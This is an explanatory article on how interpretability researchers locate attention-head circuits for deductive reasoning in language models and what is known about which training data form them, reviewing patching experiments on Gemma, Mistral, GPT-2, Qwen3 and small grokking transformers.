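# Which training data produce circuits for logical reasoning in language models

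## What it means for training data to produce a reasoning circuit

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text one piece at a time. Many of these models can also deduce a conclusion from several statements in a prompt when none of the statements contains it, and the strongest now write mathematical proofs that a computer can check line by line. Models acquire this ability in training, when an automatic procedure adjusts billions of numbers, the network's weights, so that its predictions fit a large body of text. Nobody programs the steps of the deduction. Interpretability researchers, who study the inner workings of trained networks, have located some of the components that carry out these deductions. A separate question is which texts in the training data (computer code, mathematics, formal proofs, logic puzzles, ordinary prose) cause those components to form.

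It is hard to tell which training data produce a reasoning circuit, even for the Olmo 3 models, whose developer, the Allen Institute for AI, published their training data and intermediate versions along with the finished weights. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that the main stage of training used up to 5.9 trillion tokens, which are words or parts of words. The 32-billion-weight reasoning model in the 3.1 release solves 80.1% of the puzzles in ZebraLogic, a set of grid puzzles that can be solved by deduction alone, while the earlier Olmo 2 chat model of the same size solves 13.3%. Some of that gap presumably comes from data, but the two models differ in their data at every stage and also in their tuning methods. The obvious experiment is to train again without one class of text and see what disappears. But producing the first 32-billion-weight Olmo 3 reasoning model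 took about 56 days on 1,024 graphics processors, or some $2.75 million at rental prices, and few groups can afford that for each hypothesis. Even if the puzzle score fell, researchers still wouldn't know what had changed inside the network, because the weights can't be read like a program.

### Inside a transformer

Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer takes the tokens so far and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Pretraining adjusts the weights to lower the average of −log p(next token | preceding tokens) over the training text. This objective does not measure truth or validity, so it favours a valid conclusion only where the text is likely to continue with one.

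*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the architecture in a way that later work on circuits has built on. The network first turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, and each layer reads from them, computes something and adds its result back. The running sum at each position is called the residual stream. It carries results from earlier layers to later ones without processing them itself, so the network can perform several dependent steps while predicting a single token. A final operation turns the sum at the last position into scores for the next token.

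Each layer has two parts. One consists of attention heads, which move information from earlier positions to the current one. If x_j is the vector at position j, a head adds

W_O W_V Σ_j A_ij x_j

to the stream at position i. The numbers A_ij fix where the head reads from, while the matrices W_V and W_O fix what it carries over and how it writes the result. The other part, the MLP layer (for multilayer perceptron), transforms the information at one position without drawing on the others. MLP layers hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's weights, and researchers often think of them as its store of facts. Elhage and colleagues had much less success in understanding them than in understanding attention.

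A circuit is a small set of a model's components, with the connections between them, that together perform an identifiable computation. The standard example is the induction head, which raises the probability of B after text of the form A B … A. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes the circuit behind it, which takes two attention heads in different layers. Suppose a text has mentioned Harry Potter and has just reached "Harry" again. A head in an earlier layer has already added to the vector at "Potter" the information that the preceding token was "Harry". At the second "Harry", the induction head uses this information to locate "Potter" and copy it forward as the prediction. Because the rule works whatever A and B are, Olsson and colleagues define induction heads by their effect on repeated sequences of random tokens, where no memorised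 word pair can help.

A reasoning circuit combines several given or remembered statements to reach a conclusion not stated in any of them. An induction head is not a reasoning circuit, because the token it promotes already appears in the text. Much of the most direct evidence linking training text to a model component concerns induction heads, and applying that evidence to deduction requires a separate argument.

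### Stages of training, and reasoning on and off the page

Developers train a model in stages. Pretraining comes first and is long, using a huge, mixed corpus. Mid-training is shorter and uses selected text. For Olmo 3, it covered 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen code, mathematics and question answering. A further stage on long documents produces the base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Post-training then makes it answer requests. Developers tune it on example responses and on pairs of better and worse responses. They also use reinforcement learning, which adjusts the weights by rewarding good answers that the model generates. The stages overlap in content. Ettinger and colleagues deliberately put instructions and worked reasoning traces into mid-training, so even the base model has trained on the kind of text that post-training later rewards.

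A chain of thought is a series of reasoning steps that a model writes out before its answer. Each written token becomes input for the next prediction, so the text serves as working memory. Implicit reasoning combines several steps inside the network without writing any of them out. In practice the two occur together, as in this problem from *A Implies B* (2024), a study of deduction in the open models Mistral and Gemma. The rules are "A or B implies C" and "D implies E". A is true, B is false, D is true, and the question is the truth value of C. A short written proof begins "A is true". Before writing that first letter, the network has to ignore the rule about E, pick out the rule about C, and find the fact that satisfies its condition.

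### When a shortcut gives the same answer

Højer (2025), in *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*, questions whether this counts as reasoning, arguing that a language model only maps contexts to probabilities and that its apparent logic consists of regularities in the training data. The paper also provides a measurable standard for logical reasoning. For a rule of inference such as modus ponens (from "if P then Q" and "P", infer "Q"), the model should give a probability of at least 1 − δ to every conclusion y that the rule derives from a set of premises x. Rewording that preserves the logic should shift the predicted probabilities by no more than ε. The smaller δ and ε are across many contents and wordings, the stronger the evidence that the model reasons logically. Højer's doubts about the mechanism are less persuasive, because a model can learn a rule from statistical patterns. Induction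 heads, for example, also come from next-token prediction, yet they work on random tokens.

The standard has a gap. Suppose the premises are "If Mara rings, then Tobias opens the gate. Mara rings." The valid conclusion is "Tobias opens the gate". A network could reach it by matching the second sentence to the condition of the rule and deriving the consequence. It could also reach it without logic, by writing the name that has occurred only once and then the words that followed that name. If the second sentence is instead "Tobias opens the gate", nothing follows about Mara, since Tobias may have opened it for someone else. The same procedure would still produce "Mara rings". It is a shortcut, a surface regularity that gives right answers on familiar data without any inference.

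Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2025), in *Position*, built 7,600 pairs of prompts on this pattern, one valid and one invalid in each pair, and ran them through 13 base models of 0.5 to 32 billion weights. Most of the models completed most prompts of both kinds exactly as the recipe predicts. Chan and colleagues explain this by two known copying circuits, one of them the induction head. They measured only outputs, so it remains unknown whether those circuits produced the completions in these 13 models. But the result disqualifies any test that contains only valid arguments. A model that follows the recipe would easily pass Højer's condition for modus ponens.

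The same ambiguity arises during training. Kawata, Song and colleagues (2025), in *From Shortcut to Induction Head*, study a task in which a trigger token appears twice and the model must repeat the token that followed it the first time. In their training sequences, the filler before the first trigger is always as long as the filler between the answer and the second trigger. With three filler tokens in each place, the triggers are at positions 4 and 9 and the answer is at position 5. In general, the answer in a sequence of T tokens is at position (T + 1)/2, so a network can score 100% on this data by copying the token at that position, without an induction head. Only sequences with unequal filler distinguish the two mechanisms. Test cases drawn in the same way as the training data are called in-distribution, and cases that differ from it in a stated respect, here the spacing, are called out-of-distribution.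 For a one-layer model, Kawata and colleagues prove that the diversity of spacings in the training data determines which mechanism forms.

### Three causal links

To hold that some body of text produced a reasoning circuit is to make three claims, each of which needs its own experiment:

1. Changing the data changes the model's behaviour.
2. Changing the data changes a particular component.
3. That component causes the behaviour.

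Researchers study how training data affect a model's behaviour by adding or removing code or mathematics in pretraining. They also use influence functions, which estimate how a model's output would change if one training document counted slightly more or less. To study how a component affects behaviour, they disable it in a trained model, or replace its output in one run with its output from another (activation patching), and measure how the answer changes. These interventions can show in detail what a circuit does without explaining how it arose.

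Fewer studies connect data to model components. In *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Chen, Luo and Pan (2026) adapted influence functions to estimate which training samples most affect a single attention head. They then deleted or duplicated the top samples, at most a tenth of the total, and retrained small open models from the Pythia family, with 14 to 160 million weights. Deleting the samples suppressed or delayed the formation of induction heads, while duplicating them sped it up. Deleting or duplicating randomly chosen samples had no such effect.

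Small transformers trained from scratch on artificial data can provide all three links at once, because the experimenter controls every training example and can analyze the whole network. However, these networks differ from real language models. In *A Implies B*, three-layer networks trained on the logic task solved it almost perfectly, but their mechanism was less modular than the one in Mistral and Gemma.

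Evidence that data strengthen a component and evidence that the component supports a behaviour should come from the same study, because data can strengthen a component without improving the behaviour. In *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, Sabry and Belz (2025) trained models of 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion weights on natural text, with or without short snippets in which a run of 20 random tokens occurs twice, using equal amounts of computation. At the two smaller sizes, the snippets produced induction activity in earlier layers and in slightly more heads. Scores on tasks that the model must learn from examples in the prompt stayed about the same. Sabry and Belz then disabled the strongest 2% of induction heads in each layer. On simple tasks such as capitalising a word, the half-billion-weight model trained on natural text alone lost 14.6% of its score, while the models trained with snippets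 lost 8.3% to 12.5%. At 1 billion weights, the losses were 19.5% without snippets and 8.7% to 14.5% with them. Disabling random heads also changed scores by up to about 4% at these sizes, so the ranking at half a billion weights is tentative. The finding that snippets did not improve scores is firmer.

Extra training data may change both the component and the model's behaviour without the first change causing the second. A better test would disable the component in two models, one trained with the extra data and one without it. If the component is responsible for the benefit, the difference in performance between the models should disappear.

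### Forming an ability and eliciting it

Training can form an ability by creating it in the weights, or elicit one by making the model use what the weights already hold. Test scores do not distinguish the two. Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) give an example of eliciting in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*. They fixed the first two tokens of a base model's response (a full stop with two line breaks, then "Okay") without changing its weights. The accuracy of the 7-billion-weight Olmo 3 on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, rose from 42% to 78%. A version of the model after reinforcement learning reached 75%. Whatever computation solves the additional problems was already in the weights, so some earlier text must have formed it.

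In *What Should Data Teach?*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) distinguish three things a model may lack: a computation, the content that the computation needs, and control over which available source decides the answer. One of their experiments used 512 facts that a model could recall in isolation but not within ordinary passages. More training on the facts themselves brought accuracy on an unfamiliar wording to 84.0%, compared with 82.0% for a control, while training on using the facts in passages brought it to 93.4%. The experiment tested recall rather than deduction, but a model could score poorly on deductions for the same reason. Similarly, Chan and colleagues distrust base models' scores because nothing in pretraining ensures that a model will continue a question by trying to answer it correctly.

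### Necessary, sufficient, or only faster

A class of text that affects how a circuit forms may be necessary, meaning the circuit never forms without it, or sufficient, meaning the circuit forms on that text alone. Or it may only make the circuit form faster. Chen, Luo and Pan call their influential samples both necessary and sufficient for induction heads, because deleting the samples delays the heads and duplicating them speeds the heads up. By the stricter definitions above, the samples only affected how fast the heads formed, since the models ended with comparable head scores under either treatment, and the scores still rose when a random 95% of samples had no effect on the weights.

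The pace of learning can matter a good deal. Chen, Cheng and colleagues selected 1.2 billion tokens, partly for their estimated effect on the components that match repeated tokens, and placed them at the start of a 100-billion-token run without changing the total stock of text. After 82 billion tokens, their model of about 1.5 billion weights matched the final performance of the ordinary run, and it stayed ahead to the end. Performance here means prediction of held-out text, which doesn't directly show the state of a circuit. Pace also affects which data are necessary, because every training run ends. If a circuit needs ten trillion tokens to form, a model trained on six trillion won't have it, and text that would have made it form in time was necessary for that model. A claim that some data are necessary should therefore state how many tokens the model was trained on.

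Removing data can also miss a dependence entirely when one kind of text can substitute for another. If code and mathematics could each produce the same circuit, a model trained without one of them would still develop it. Only a training run that excluded both would show that the circuit depended on them.

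## Circuits found in trained models that carry out deductions

To trace a reasoning circuit back to the training data that produced it, researchers first need to identify the circuit. They have found several in trained models, most of them small sets of attention heads that the model's answer to a logic problem depends on. They find these heads by overwriting some of the model's activations as it runs and checking whether the answer changes.

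### Activation patching and path patching

Activation patching needs a clean prompt with one right answer and a corrupted prompt that has the same length and layout but differs in a detail that changes the answer. In the problem from *A Implies B*, one rule leads from A or B to C and another from D to E, and the facts make A true, B false and D true. Replacing C with E in the question is enough to change the answer, because a short proof about C begins with "A" and a proof about E begins with "D".

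Researchers measure the network's preference between the two answers as a logit difference. Logits are the scores that the network gives to possible next tokens before it turns them into probabilities. If t is the right token for the clean prompt and t′ the right token for the corrupted one, then

Δ = logit(t) − logit(t′)

A model that solves both prompts has a positive Δ on the clean prompt (Δ_clean) and a negative one on the corrupted prompt (Δ_corrupt). The researcher now runs one prompt again, overwrites the output of a single head with the output that the same head gave on the other prompt, and records the new value, Δ_patched. Nguyen, Dang and Inoue (2026), in *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models*, put every result on one scale:

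score = (Δ_patched − Δ_corrupt) / (Δ_clean − Δ_corrupt)

A score of 1 means the patched run behaves like the clean run, and 0 means it behaves like the corrupted run. Patching a head's clean output into the corrupted run measures its sufficiency, which is high if the head can restore the right answer. Patching its corrupted output into the clean run measures its necessity. A low necessity score means the head is necessary, because corrupting it destroys the clean behaviour.

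Suppose Δ is 4 on the clean prompt and −4 on the corrupted one. If a head's clean output raises the corrupted run to 0, its sufficiency is 4/8, or 0.5. If its corrupted output lowers the clean run only to 3, its necessity is 7/8, or 0.875. This head can restore half of the behaviour, but corrupting its output has little effect, presumably because other heads do the same work.

Path patching traces influence from one head, the sender, to a later one, the receiver. In the version that Nguyen and colleagues use, the researcher runs the clean prompt with the sender's output corrupted and records the receiver's output. The researcher then runs the clean prompt again, replacing only the receiver's output with the recorded one. The fall in Δ shows how much of the sender's effect passes through the receiver. Nguyen and colleagues let all other components vary, whereas the original method holds them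 fixed, so a link in their diagrams may run through heads in between.

### One deduction in Gemma-2-9B

*A Implies B* applies these methods to Mistral-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Gemma-2-27B. Every prompt contains a few solved examples before the new problem. On problems where the two-condition rule uses "or", Mistral wrote a correct proof and answer about 70% of the time and Gemma-2-9B about 83%. Gemma-2-27B reached 86% on a fuller version that also has "and" rules, although an appendix describes its accuracy as nearly perfect. When a model fails on an "or" rule, the first letter of its proof is always wrong, so the analysis focuses on how the network produces that letter.

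An attention head compares a query vector computed at its own position with key vectors at earlier positions, then copies value vectors from the positions that match best. Patching queries, keys and values separately shows whether a head's contribution depends on where it reads or on what it copies.

Here is the route from the question about C to the letter A in Gemma-2-9B, where 19.11 means head 11 in layer 19. Attention shares exclude the solved examples.

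1. At the C in the question, head 19.11 places over 85% of its attention on the C that ends the rule "A or B implies C". Information in a transformer flows only forward through the text, so the vector at that earlier C can already contain the rule's conditions, A and B. This is a rule-locating head.
2. The prompt ends in a colon, and the network has to predict the first letter from there. At the colon, head 23.6 places about 50% of its attention on the question's C, roughly five times the next largest share. Patching its values changes the answer, while patching its queries or keys does not. It is a rule-moving head, with a fixed reading position and contents that vary.
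3. Also at the colon, the fact-processing head 26.12 places about 60% of its attention on the sentence stating that A is true.
4. The decision head 30.9 places about 80% of its attention on the letter A itself, and the network writes "A".

Each family has several heads, for a total of 13. To test whether these 13 are enough, the researchers let them run normally on the clean prompt and froze all other attention heads at their outputs from the corrupted prompt. Δ reached 94% of its normal value. A similar circuit in Mistral reached 98%. With every head frozen, the figure is −100%, so the network favors D over A as strongly as it normally favors A over D. The table shows the result of freezing one family along with the heads outside the circuit.

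| Family frozen | Its heads in Gemma-2-9B | Δ as a share of normal, Gemma-2-9B | Same, Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-locating | 19.11, 21.7, 22.5, 23.12 | −97% | −102% |
| Rule-moving | 20.7, 23.6, 24.15 | −40% | −99% |
| Fact-processing | 24.5, 25.7, 26.0, 26.12 | 17% | −25% |
| Decision | 28.12, 30.9 | −111% | −89% |

*A Implies B* calls all four families of heads critical. That description fits the rule-locating and decision heads, but Gemma-2-9B still slightly favors the right letter without its fact-processing heads. The choice of prompts probably explains this. Clean and corrupted prompts differ only in which rule the question is about, so Δ compares A with D, and a network can get that comparison right by finding the rule, without using the facts it would need to choose A over B.

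In a separate experiment, the researchers tested that choice by swapping the truth values of A and B, which makes B the correct first letter. Fact-processing heads 25.7 and 26.12 and both decision heads then had large effects. So did head 27.15, which is not among the 13. The researchers also swapped the positions of the two rules, which doesn't change the answer. Patching in the keys from the reordered prompt disrupted the rule-locating heads most, as expected if those heads find the rule by its content.

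Gemma-2-27B has the same four families, along with heads that attend to the words "and" and "or" and affect the answer when those words change. Some of its fact-processing heads influence the output directly instead of going through the decision heads.

Networks trained only on such problems solve them differently. The researchers trained small transformers without MLP layers on 2 million examples with longer chains of rules. The smallest that reliably reached 100% accuracy had three layers of three attention heads. When the question concerns a chain of simple rules, with no "and" or "or", this network computes the first letter by its second layer, and a linear classifier can read it from the vector at the question's variable with over 97% accuracy. The third layer places over 90% of its attention on that position and only passes the letter on. When the chain contains "and" or "or", the third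 layer places less than 5% of its attention there and completes a partial answer from the first two layers. A single direction in the second layer's output controls which method the network uses. Subtracting it during a simple-chain problem makes the network begin the proof for the other chain.

This network scores higher than Gemma or Mistral but combines steps that they split among separate heads. The comparison cannot show whether broad training text causes this split, because the small networks also have far fewer layers and no MLPs.

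### Answers given without written steps

The letter A names a premise that the prompt already states is true. The conclusion, that C is true, doesn't appear until the end of the written proof. The 13 heads have been shown only to select the premise, by combining a question, a rule and some facts.

Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, instead required models to give the conclusion immediately. For example, a prompt might state that A is true and B is false, define C as "not A or not B", and end with "C is". The correct next token is "True", or "False" if B is changed to true. The prompts cover 11 kinds of logical rule, including De Morgan's laws, with one or two steps of inference. The models were Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-14B, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct.

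Chen, Yan and colleagues replaced the activity at one part of the prompt with an average, layer by layer. This did the most damage in early layers for the facts, in middle layers for the definition, and in late layers for the question. The order stayed the same when the definition came before the facts. Part of this order follows from the architecture, because the answer comes from the last position and the final layers' output at earlier positions can't affect it.

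Through the middle layers, the effect of patching shifts from the truth values in the facts to the places where the definition mentions A and B. The researchers interpret this shift as the network binding values to variables. The truth values still affect the answer in late layers, more so for rules that the models find harder (an average correlation of 0.45).

Certain heads attend from the question or the definition back to the words "True" and "False". Disabling the 64 strongest of these in Qwen3-14B changed the probability gap between the right and wrong answers by −0.74, compared with +0.04 for disabling heads outside the identified roles. Mistral lost much of its accuracy even when random heads were disabled. Llama was right only 60% of the time on facts-first prompts before any heads were disabled, and disabling any of the identified groups gave about the same result. So the evidence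 for specialised heads in this study comes mainly from the Qwen3 models.

### Deductions written out in full

Nguyen and colleagues looked for the circuits behind the chain of thought that most current models write before answering a hard question. Their prompts contain 8 to 18 facts and rules about letters and demonstrate a fixed format. At every step, the model lists the known facts, picks one or two of them, names a rule and writes down the new fact. Once the format is clear, most of these tokens are nearly certain. The less predictable tokens are mostly those that determine which fact to pick, whether to pick another or stop, and which rule to apply.

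Each decision has its own corrupted prompts. For the choice of rule, suppose Rule 3 derives N from L, and the model has just picked L. In the corrupted prompt, Rule 2 derives N from L instead, and Rule 3 has a condition that the known facts do not meet. The correct continuation changes from 3 to 2, and the rest of the step can stay the same.

The researchers ranked all heads by their sufficiency at the token just before the decision, then patched the top 30 together on new prompts. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, these 30 heads, about 3% of the total, restored nearly all of the logit difference for choosing a fact and for choosing a rule, and roughly 60–85% for stopping. The same proportion of heads gave comparable results in the other models, including a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its weights for each token. Patching the top 30 heads that read the facts and rules from the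 problem statement, which are in earlier layers, usually restored much less.

Nguyen and colleagues then disabled the leading heads for all three decisions, including the reading heads, by setting their outputs to zero. These were again about 3% of each model's heads. They tested the models on two public benchmarks. ProntoQA uses invented categories ("every numpus is a tumpus") and true-or-false questions, so guessing gives 50% accuracy. ProofWriter has facts and rules in simple English and three possible answers, so guessing gives 33.3%.

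| Model, with heads disabled | ProntoQA accuracy | Output still in the format | ProofWriter accuracy | Output still in the format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.0% | 100% | 33.3% | 94.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.0% | 2.8% | 33.3% | 1.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.4% | 15.8% | 34.2% | 44.0% |
| phi-4 | 35.0% | 99.8% | 41.0% | 99.7% |

Disabling the same number of randomly chosen heads did far less harm. The evidence is stronger for some of the four models than for others. The Qwen3 models mostly stopped following the format, so their scores could reflect either a loss of reasoning or a general breakdown in writing. Llama scored zero on ProntoQA because it looped until the length limit without ever giving an answer. The clearest case is phi-4, which kept writing well-formed steps with wrong contents. In one example, it started from the fact that Rex is a jompus, cited a rule about what numpuses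 are like, and concluded that Rex is a numpus. It then added this false conclusion to its list of facts, as the format requires.

MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, shows whether disabling the heads impairs only deduction. Disabling the heads for a single decision lowered the MMLU scores of Qwen3-8B and phi-4 little more than disabling random heads did, but it lowered those of Llama and Qwen3-4B more. Disabling all three sets lowered MMLU scores further, though far less than the logic scores. So the heads matter especially for deduction but also contribute to other tasks. Setting outputs to zero also puts a network in a state that never occurs in normal use, which may account for some of the loss on every test.

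### Syllogisms and believable content

Kim, Valentino and Freitas (2024), in *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models*, studied GPT-2 Medium, a much older model with 345 million weights. Their main task was to complete the syllogism "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are", where the next token should be C and the main wrong alternative is B. They corrupted the prompt by changing the second B to an unrelated letter, which breaks the link between the premises.

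Early heads promote the wrong answer, B, when the words "A are" recur, because those words came before B in the first premise. Meanwhile, induction heads gather the information that B occurs in both premises, and head 11.10 uses it to lower the score of B. Later heads carry C to the final position. Kim and colleagues call this error correction, which differs from how a trained logician would apply a rule.

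Keeping only this circuit, with all other heads replaced by their average output, fully restored the model's performance on syllogisms written with letters. The circuit also worked with numbers in place of letters and with "each … is" in place of "all … are". Across all 15 syllogistic forms that are valid without further assumptions, GPT-2 Medium's accuracy ranged from 4% to 84%. The circuit was necessary and sufficient for the four forms on which the model scored at least 60%, all of them affirmative. Accuracy was at most 59% on forms with a negative premise.

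In GPT-2 Medium, the meaning of the words affects the answer, although only the logical form should. When the premises were true statements about the world, the circuit remained necessary and restored much of the performance. When a premise was false, as in "All pilots are people. All people are blond", the circuit was still necessary but no longer sufficient. Kim and colleagues suspect that other heads, which carry knowledge about the world, are responsible. They also tested changing only the subject ("pilots" in this example), which should not affect whether the sentence ends in "blond" or "people". The average logit difference did not change when the terms were letters, but it fell by 0.66 when they were words, although individual cases varied widely.

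Content also affects the answers of newer models. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025) tests models on syllogisms in which logic and intuition agree and on syllogisms in which they conflict. Of 14 models, 12 did better when the two agreed, and the average advantage across all 14 was 10.8 percentage points. The advantage was 46.9 points for Llama 3.2 3B Instruct and 1.4 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which got 98.6% of the conflicting cases right. These figures measure only the models' answers, so the attention heads responsible could differ from those in GPT-2.

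### Valid conclusions as by-products of plausible text

Lowering a repeated term's score and writing the remaining term is close to the shortcut that Chan and colleagues describe. Take the prompt "All A are B. Some B are C. Therefore, all A are". The conclusion "all A are C" does not follow, since the B's that are C need not include any A's. Yet B occurs twice and C once, in the same places as in the valid syllogism. Kim and colleagues tested the circuit only on valid forms, so their results don't show whether it would promote C here too.

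Chan and colleagues' argument applies to base models in general, because pretraining rewards likely text, whether or not it is correct. Good textbooks include deliberate mistakes. The researchers found a passage in an Olmo model's pretraining corpus that demonstrates a common error in supply-and-demand analysis, and another that shows a flawed solution to a Bayesian inference problem. A base model could therefore continue a text well by answering a question wrongly and then explaining the error.

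Chan and colleagues explain valid conclusions as by-products of two copying circuits, an induction head and a second circuit that lowers the score of a name that has already occurred twice, which favours the other name. Together, these circuits would produce both valid and invalid conclusions, from "either … or" premises as well as "if … then" ones. Chan and colleagues conclude that such outputs are evidence of neither reasoning ability nor reasoning errors. They add that circuits found in base models may not be the ones a model uses after post-training.

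Circuit analysts can answer much of this objection by using patching to test what a model's components compute, which matters more than whether the model is trying to be correct. In *A Implies B*, swapping the truth values of A and B doesn't change where each letter appears or how often. A procedure that relies on repetition would therefore write the same first letter before and after the swap, namely E, the only letter that occurs once. Gemma-2-9B and Mistral usually write the right letter, and patching identifies heads that respond to the truth values. The worry about base models also doesn't apply to the circuits found by Nguyen and colleagues and by Chen, Yan and colleagues, since both groups studied post-trained models.

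The reply is weaker for invalid arguments. Nguyen and colleagues removed every problem whose rules and facts did not settle the question, and every expression in the prompts of Chen, Yan and colleagues has a definite truth value. Neither set shows what the heads do when a conclusion seems to follow but does not. An analyst could test this by pairing a valid prompt with an invalid one that has the same layout, such as the two syllogisms about A, B and C. A circuit that responds to validity should promote C only in the valid prompt.

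### How far a circuit depends on the prompts that revealed it

Patching can find only components whose outputs differ between the two prompts. When the prompts differ only in the question, both runs are identical up to that point, including anything the model has already worked out about the rules and facts. *A Implies B* acknowledges that its circuit is narrow in this sense. But it also describes the models as lazy, meaning that they leave the rules and facts largely unprocessed until they reach the question. Patching with only the question changed cannot establish this by itself, because it would miss any earlier processing.

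The circuit a model uses for a task can also depend on the prompt's wording. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts that test whether GPT-2 Small makes a verb agree with its subject. The circuits fell into two groups by sentence template, and the groups shared almost no connections. Wu and colleagues doubt that anyone can find one complete circuit for a task, since people can phrase it in endless ways. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, report similar clusters for a task that requires picking the right name. The circuit depends on the order of the names in GPT-2 and on small changes of wording in Pythia.

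Different sets of components may still do the same job. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that functional results carried over almost fully between independent samples of prompts, with transfer ratios of 0.990 to 1.017. None of these three studies concerns deduction. For written-out deductions, Nguyen and colleagues compared the five leading heads for each role in their symbolic format with those in two formats that use ordinary sentences. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, at least three of the five heads were the same for every role. In Qwen3-8B, this held for seven of the ten roles. All three formats follow the same sequence of steps, so the overlap provides little evidence about free-form reasoning.

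When several heads carry the same information, disabling one changes little, so a search that tests heads one at a time can miss all of them. Mistral's heads share keys and values in groups of four. Patching a whole group in layer 9 had a strong effect that was largely hidden when its heads were patched individually, and the researchers added two of those heads to the circuit. Redundancy also complicates experiments on training data. If removing some class of text causes a model to lose a head, the model might still answer as well as before because other heads make up for the loss.

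Researchers also choose which cases to analyse. Chen, Yan and colleagues kept only pairs in which the model answered both the clean and the corrupted prompt correctly. When the facts came first, this left about 75–77% of pairs for the Qwen3 models, 38% for Llama and 35% for Mistral. A model guessing between true and false would get both prompts right a quarter of the time, so many of the pairs kept for Llama and Mistral may be lucky guesses. The attention shares for Mistral's decision heads likewise come only from problems it solved. This selection makes the measurements cleaner but leaves open what happens on the other problems, where the same circuit may run on bad input or the network may do something else.

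A model can also show the expected pattern without the ability to solve syllogisms. Kim and colleagues found suppression consistent with that pattern in Pythia models with 410 million and 1 billion parameters, but the smaller model completed 99% of the letter syllogisms correctly and the larger one 30%.

### What the circuits reveal about their origin

Patching and disabling change the activity of a trained model but not the data it was trained on, so none of these experiments shows which data formed the heads. The studies offer only indirect evidence on this question. Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B were trained on different data with different procedures, yet they have similar circuits. *A Implies B* takes this as a sign that such components arise in pretraining generally, since the models are unlikely to have trained on these exact problems. The similarity makes it unlikely that one unusual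 dataset produced the circuits, but it doesn't show whether code, mathematics or ordinary prose did, because both models' training data could easily include all three.

Kim and colleagues come closest to varying the data. They compared GPT-2 Medium with a copy further trained on argumentative texts meant to teach critical thinking. The two models' activation patterns were almost indistinguishable, so the researchers infer that the circuit comes from pretraining. But GPT-2 was pretrained on a broad collection of web pages, and the comparison does not show which of them mattered.

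## Small transformers trained from scratch on controlled data

Researchers who train a small transformer on invented data know how often each fact occurs and in what form, and the network can't have learned the facts from any other source. Training takes days or weeks on modest hardware, so they can remove one kind of example and train the model again. Nobody outside the companies that built Mistral or Gemma can list those models' training data, remove part of it and retrain them. With a small model, researchers can also save the weights during training and apply patching to each saved version to find out when the parts of a circuit appear.

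### Stored facts and the deductions that follow from them

Several of these studies build on an experiment that Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) describe in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*. They invented 2,000 entities and 200 relations. Each entity has 20 relations, and each of these leads to another entity picked at random, which makes 40,000 atomic facts. A real counterpart would be "Barack's wife is Michelle". Two atomic facts that share an entity yield an inferred fact:

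(h, r₁, b) and (b, r₂, t) ⟹ (h, r₁, r₂, t)

An example of implicit reasoning over remembered facts is inferring that Barack's wife was born in 1964 from the facts that his wife is Michelle and that Michelle was born in 1964. The network receives only the head entity h (Barack) and the two relations (wife and birth year), and it has to predict the tail entity t (1964). The bridge entity b (Michelle) does not appear in the question, and the network cannot write it down before answering.

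The researchers set aside 5% of the atomic facts, 2,000 in all. The training set contains every atomic fact, including these, plus a random share of the inferred facts that can be built from the other 38,000. The in-distribution test uses inferred facts that are also built from the 38,000 but were left out of training. The out-of-distribution test uses inferred facts built from the 2,000, which appear in training only as isolated statements.

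The main variable is the ratio of inferred to atomic facts in training:

φ = (inferred facts in the training set) / (in-distribution atomic facts)

At a ratio of 7.2, an eight-layer transformer got over 99% of its training examples right after about 14,000 steps, but by then it had never answered more than 9.2% of the in-distribution test questions correctly. With further training on the same data, its accuracy on these unseen deductions kept rising until it was almost perfect, after roughly 50 times as many steps. This is an example of grokking, in which a network generalises long after it has fitted its training data. Out-of-distribution accuracy stayed at zero even after 2 million steps.

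A higher ratio shortens the delay between fitting the training data and generalising. At a ratio of 18, the network reached 96.7% on unseen deductions before it had finished fitting the training data. Changing the number of entities while holding the ratio at 9 left the delay at about the same number of passes through the data. Wang and colleagues conclude that the distribution of the data matters here rather than the quantity, contrary to earlier explanations of grokking that relied on a critical amount of data.

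Every entity has 20 facts in all of these runs, so the ratio of deductions to facts rises in step with the share of possible deductions used in training, and the experiment can't show which of the two matters. Each bridge entity has about 19 in-distribution facts, so the 38,000 facts yield some 722,000 possible deductions, and the ratio can't go much above 19. A ratio of 7.2 therefore means the network trained on 38% of all possible deductions, and a ratio of 18 means 95%.

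### Why a general circuit replaces memorised answers

To find the mechanism, Wang and colleagues patched activations in a network trained at a ratio of 9. They also used the logit lens, which turns a vector from the middle of the network into token scores as if it had come from the last layer. The circuit has two stages:

1. In the lower layers, at the position of r₁, the network looks up the fact (h, r₁, b). By layer 5 the vector there contains the bridge entity b. The vector at the position of r₂ still holds only r₂.
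2. In the upper layers, the network combines b with r₂, looks up the fact (b, r₂, t) and writes t as its answer.

In weights saved during training, the bridge entity was already readable in layer 5 when grokking began, but patching that vector had very little effect on the answer. The effect of patching grew steadily as accuracy on unseen deductions rose. The network therefore had the first stage early and built the second gradually. Until the second stage developed, the network was probably answering from memory, associating each combination of h, r₁ and r₂ directly with its answer.

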